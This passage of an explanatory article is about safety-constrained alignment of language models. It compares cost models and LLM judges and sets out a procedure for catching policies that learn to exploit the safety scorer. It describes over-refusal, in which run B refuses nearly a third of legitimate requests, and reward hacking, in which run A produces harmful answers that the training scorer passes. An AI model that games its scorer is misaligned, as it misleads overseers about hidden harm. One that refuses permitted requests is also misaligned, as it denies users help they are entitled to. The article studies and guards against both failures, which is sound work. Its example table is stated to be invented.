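Their helpfulness results show that the size of an improvement can depend on the scorer. Among prompts where the cost model classified both Llama policies' responses as safe, the training reward model scored the new policy's response higher 70% of the time. On 100 randomly chosen test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new policy's response 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-4 also favored the new policy, but by a smaller margin, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because the prompts differ.

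*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports a sharper disagreement, between the Beaver unified cost model and GPT-4o-mini. It uses best-of-N selection, which samples several responses to each prompt from an unchanged language model and picks the one with the highest R − λC. Like training, this favours responses that the scorer wrongly passes, although it can choose only from what the unchanged model writes. The cost model rated the selected Llama-3.2-3B responses very harmful with λ at 0 and much less harmful at the calibrated value of 0.6, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings for the same 1,024 prompts hardly changed.

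The paper recommends the Beaver models over GPT-4o-mini for measuring how well a policy meets the constraint. Across all the methods tested, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the Beaver scores. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, so it would miss a trade-off between them.

That may be part of the explanation, but a low correlation between the two Beaver scores doesn't show that either is accurate. GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did rise with λ for three other methods, which apply the score token by token, so the judge could detect a clear effect of λ. The Beaver model and the paper's cost model were also both trained on the Peking group's annotations, so they could easily share mistakes. Human labels for a few hundred of the best-of-N responses would show which scorer is more accurate.

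### A check to run during training

A developer can look for both kinds of failure with the same procedure, whether the cost comes from a trained cost model or a guard:

1. Set aside two groups of prompts that the policy will never train on. One contains harmful requests. The other contains legitimate requests, some of them ordinary and some that sound dangerous.
2. Choose a judge from a different developer, trained on different labels, and have people check a sample of its verdicts. Don't use this judge to choose between versions of the policy, because repeated selection would gradually make it part of the training signal.
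3. Before training and at regular intervals during it, have the policy answer both groups of prompts. Record the training scorer's verdict and the judge's verdict on every response to a harmful request.
4. Calculate the hidden harm, which is the share of all these responses that the judge calls unsafe and the training scorer passes. Count the scorer's false alarms separately, because they can cancel out missed harm in the two averages.
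5. Count refusals of the legitimate requests. Then have people read some of the other answers and say whether each did what the user asked, since a refusal detector won't catch an answer that hedges until it is useless.
6. Have people label a random sample of the responses that the training scorer passed. If they read 300 and find none unsafe, the true share is probably below 1%.

The results might look like these invented ones, in which two runs start from the same policy and end with the same score from the training scorer:

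| Stage | Unsafe (training scorer) | Unsafe (judge) | Hidden harm | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Halfway, both runs | 12% | 15% | 4% | 5% |
| End of run A | 3% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| End of run B | 3% | 4% | 1% | 31% |

Run A has exploited the scorer. Its hidden harm, meaning harmful answers that the scorer passes, has doubled since the start. Run B really is safer, but it refuses nearly a third of legitimate requests.

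The developer should measure hidden harm as a share of all responses, because the scorer's miss rate can rise even when hidden harm falls. Before training, the scorer misses 5 of the 33 points of harm, or 15%. At the halfway stage, it misses 4 of 15, or 27%, because the policy has mostly stopped giving the harmful answers that are easy to recognise. WildGuard's rising miss rate in the Qwen experiment could have the same innocent cause.

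Small samples can mislead here too. WildJailbreak has only 210 legitimate prompts, so a change in the refusal rate from 4% to 5% is within sampling noise, but a change to 31% is too large to be explained that way.

For run A, the developer should stop training and have people label the responses on which the scorer and the judge disagree. The developer can use those labels to train a new cost model or fine-tune the guard, and should then resume training from a policy checkpoint saved before hidden harm began to rise. The developer should also measure the new scorer's mean bias before reusing the old budget. For run B, a better harm scorer may not help, because the refusals really are harmless. The developer could loosen the budget if it is stricter than necessary, add legitimate requests to the training prompts, or set a separate limit on refusing them.
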